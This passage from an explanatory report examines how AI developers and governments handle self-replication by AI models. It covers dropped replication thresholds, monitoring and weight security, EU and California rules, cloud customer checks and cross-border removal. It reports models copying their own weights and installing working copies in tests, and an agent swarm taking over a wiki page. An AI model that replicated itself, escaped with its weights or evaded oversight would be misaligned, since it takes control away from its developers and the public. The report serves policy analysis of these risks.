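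The companies can keep that share down by being strict only where a mistake is hard to reverse. A request for a quote from an unknown haulier commits nobody, so the locked-down agent can send it immediately, but a person must approve a payment to the same haulier. If the gateway's log shows 200 rejected attempts a week to add a note for the driver, the companies should probably create a short menu of approved notes before someone finds another way to send notes.

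## How developers and governments treat self-replication

The furniture companies' agreement binds only the companies that signed it, so rules for everyone else have to come from model developers or governments.

Developers mainly rely on capability thresholds, which are test results that oblige them to add safeguards or stop. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked area needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, an upcoming model. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and kept many training and testing jobs paused until they met stricter security rules. No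 test of self-replication obliges OpenAI to add safeguards or stop, and the same seems to be true of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### From a red line to a threshold

One of the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017 after a conference in California, calls for strict safety and control measures on AI systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. The principle allows self-replication under those controls. A meeting of Chinese and Western AI scientists in Beijing in March 2024 produced a stricter red line, signed by Bengio and Hinton, which requires human approval and help for self-replication.

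Neither text specifies a test, or what a developer must do when a model fails it. The companies' early policies went further. In August 2024 METR reviewed the policies published so far, and gave autonomous replication as one example of a capability with a threshold, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Within about eight months, all three of the leading developers had dropped or downgraded it:

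| Company | Early policy | Change | Latest text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Trigger for stricter safeguards (September 2023) | Reduced to a note (October 2024) | Apparently no threshold |
| Google DeepMind | A critical level for models that could pay for and run copies of themselves on rented hardware (May 2024) | Level removed (February 2025) | No level, but security measures against a model's copying itself out |
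| OpenAI | Part of a tracked category, "Model Autonomy" (2023) | Moved to a research category (April 2025) | Research category |

### Anthropic: gone before version 3.0

The online article *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year*, from Live in the Future, is broadly right that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI now has a trigger for self-replication. But it says Anthropic removed self-replication from its thresholds in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, and that date is wrong by more than a year.

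The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made early signs of autonomous replication a trigger for ASL-3, a set of stricter security and release rules. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary published at the time, the October 2024 rewrite kept only a parenthetical note that replication might warrant attention. AGORA's summary of that version, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, gives weapons development and autonomous AI research as examples of what would require ASL-3. Live in the Future itself reports that Anthropic had downgraded replication to a "checkpoint" by late 2024. A checkpoint doesn't trigger stricter rules automatically, so version 3.0 had no automatic trigger to remove.

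Even before the rewrite, the test had become less specific and measured general autonomy more than copying. According to a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic had started to use five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model reached the warning level if it passed at least half of them, and one success in ten attempts was enough to pass a task.

Anthropic's change log for the policy runs to version 3.3 of May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The log is detailed enough to record that one round of tests finished three days late, but it doesn't mention replication or explain why the policy dropped it. The thresholds discussed for the current version cover chemical and biological weapons and AI research.

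A threshold for AI research is a poor substitute for one for self-replication, because a model can be good at most of the work of replication and still be below the research threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, though it admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out. The same model later installed a working copy of another model in 81% of Palisade's runs.

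### OpenAI: a research category

OpenAI tracks a category only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. It does not yet track autonomous replication and adaptation because it considers the threat models not mature enough for that level of scrutiny, though it thinks they could qualify later. In the meantime, it has committed to developing the threat models and tests.

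OpenAI's framework lists a "potential response" for each research category, which for replication is to make it a tracked category. OpenAI doesn't specify what result would lead to that, so a model could replicate in every test and its release wouldn't automatically be delayed.

The definition is also narrow. It covers a model that survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and commits illegal acts that together cause severe harm, but only if it does this without using capabilities from a tracked category. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a population of AI scammers that nobody can remove would fall well short. An agent that spreads by breaking into servers would instead come under cybersecurity, which does have thresholds. A model that replicates by hacking well-defended machines would therefore probably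 face strict safeguards anyway, while one that rents its servers might not.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, has three tiers for loss of control. One example in the highest tier is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity while people try to stop it. This ability is close to replication, though OpenAI doesn't use the word. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

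OpenAI's practical safeguards have changed faster than its categories. After the Hugging Face attack, the company announced a monitoring system that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the system requires computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power it monitors. By November, the company was also training its frontier models without live internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). These measures could catch a rogue deployment inside the company, even though no replication test triggers them, but they do not address a copy that is already outside.

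### Google DeepMind: other levels and secure weights

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no level for replication. Its nearest equivalent is a level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level if it understands its surroundings and can get past basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company then has to assess the risk periodically, including the risk from internal use.

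Rules on securing model weights also apply to replication. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security as models get better at AI research, and notes that the same security protects against a model that tries to copy itself out. This addresses the most dangerous case, a secret frontier model that escapes with its own weights. But the company may accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

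Google DeepMind gives no specific reason for leaving replication out of its critical levels. It says only that it identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each level at the minimum capability needed for one of them. Copying might not need its own level under this approach if it causes severe harm only in combination with hacking or deception. But copying also makes harm from any source harder to stop, and a framework organised by type of harm can easily leave this out.

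### Did the rules loosen as the models improved?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave up the threshold in October 2024, February 2025 and April 2025, respectively, before the May 2025 release of the model behind the 6% figure. These dates don't fit Live in the Future's claim that the guardrails came down "in near-perfect lockstep" with the rise from 6% to 81%. The companies' models were still bad at copying themselves at the time, so the companies can't have dropped the threshold to release models that had already crossed it.

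A fairer criticism is that none of them has restored the threshold. OpenAI's main objection was that the threat models were immature. Palisade, Guan and colleagues, and Anthropic's researchers have since tested most stages of replication, so a threshold would be much easier to write now than in early 2025. For example, a developer could require stronger safeguards once a model can enter a defended machine, install a working copy of itself and have that copy repeat the process. OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise its framework, and the revision would be a good opportunity to add a replication threshold.

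### Public rules

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists self-replication as a possible source of loss of control, one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the EU's AI Act requires them to manage such risks either way. OpenAI's definition of loss of control is very similar, but it mentions self-improvement twice and omits self-replication, possibly because of a drafting mistake.

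Under the code, each developer sets its own risk levels and explains to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. The code sets no fixed limit on replication.

The AI Act may also miss small models that could spread on household hardware. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens would take about 6.5 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. The European Commission can designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, but only after someone notices the danger.

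Official scientific reports inform these rules but don't bind anyone. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio and published in February 2026, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The Hugging Face attack five months later is a reason to revisit that conclusion but doesn't refute it, since OpenAI could always end its agents' runs. The UN's scientific panel on AI can't set limits either. The General Assembly asked it for reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it.

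None of these rules sets common limits for federated agents. The EU code asks model developers to consider whether a model might collude or conflict with other AI systems, but the café chain and the wholesaler aren't model developers, so the code doesn't oblige them to keep a joint log or agree on how to shut down both sides. The joint government guidance that CISA released and the Australian framework by Reid and colleagues address companies that use agents, but neither is binding, so for now the limits on a federation depend almost entirely on private agreements.

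### Levers outside the developer

**Customer checks by cloud providers** apply to copies of AI agents that rent their hardware. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, including how they pay. The rule was still not final a year later, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. It was not designed for runaway agents and would not have covered a copy that rented a server in an American's name.

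A copy that consists only of files can run on almost any small server, so catching it would require checking every customer, which would be a heavy burden. Checking only people who rent several AI chips at once would affect far fewer customers and still cover copies that carry a large model. However, no customer check would catch copies on hijacked machines or an agent worm, whose victims have already passed any check their provider makes.

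**Model hosts** can cut off copies of an agent that consist only of files, but not copies that run their own weights. This is probably the fastest response, because a single company can act without a court order. It works less well against a worm, because closing the accounts of infected agents would punish their owners and interrupt legitimate work. Filtering out the worm's text would be better.

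**Incident reporting** can cover every kind of spread, but all it does is inform people who might act. Under the EU code, a developer has five days to report a serious security breach, including a model copying its own weights out. The population in the earlier example, which doubles every 33 hours, would grow about twelvefold in that time. California's law on frontier AI also requires reports, but loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A copy that runs on a rented server without hurting anyone might therefore go unreported, unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe.

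Companies can report more than the law requires. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary reporting scheme, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour. Earlier that month, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that another swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that OpenAI had failed to disclose it. Voluntary reports help people learn what goes wrong, but they are weak evidence that nothing else has happened.

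**Cross-border removal** means deleting an agent's copies from hijacked machines in several countries. Police already do something similar with ordinary malware. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a spying program called PlugX from about 4,200 computers in the United States, using a way French investigators had found to send the program a self-delete command. The American court orders covered only machines in the United States, so other countries had to clean up their own. A replicating agent might have no self-delete command, and copies in a country that didn't cooperate could reinfect machines elsewhere. This kind of operation would be less useful against a worm that consists of text in people's files, because removing the text without damaging their agents is more delicate than deleting a program.

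### Why open-weight models are the hardest case

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, download sites can remove the files, but anyone who already has them can pass them on. Customer checks and police action can still reach the hardware that copies run on, but only one machine or account at a time.

The best time to intervene is therefore before release. OpenAI says releasing a model's weights can require a new assessment, and that its tests should then account for users who retrain the model. That is the right approach, but a threshold applies only to the companies that adopt it. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR. They don't include Alibaba, whose Qwen models copied their own weights in Palisade's experiments, or Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2.

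OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must announce the change, remain more careful than the competitor, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. One careless open release could therefore weaken the rules elsewhere. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI has since called for international standards that cover both open and closed models. OpenAI has a commercial interest in restricting free competitors, but a replication threshold that left out open-weight models would not cover the copies that are hardest to remove.
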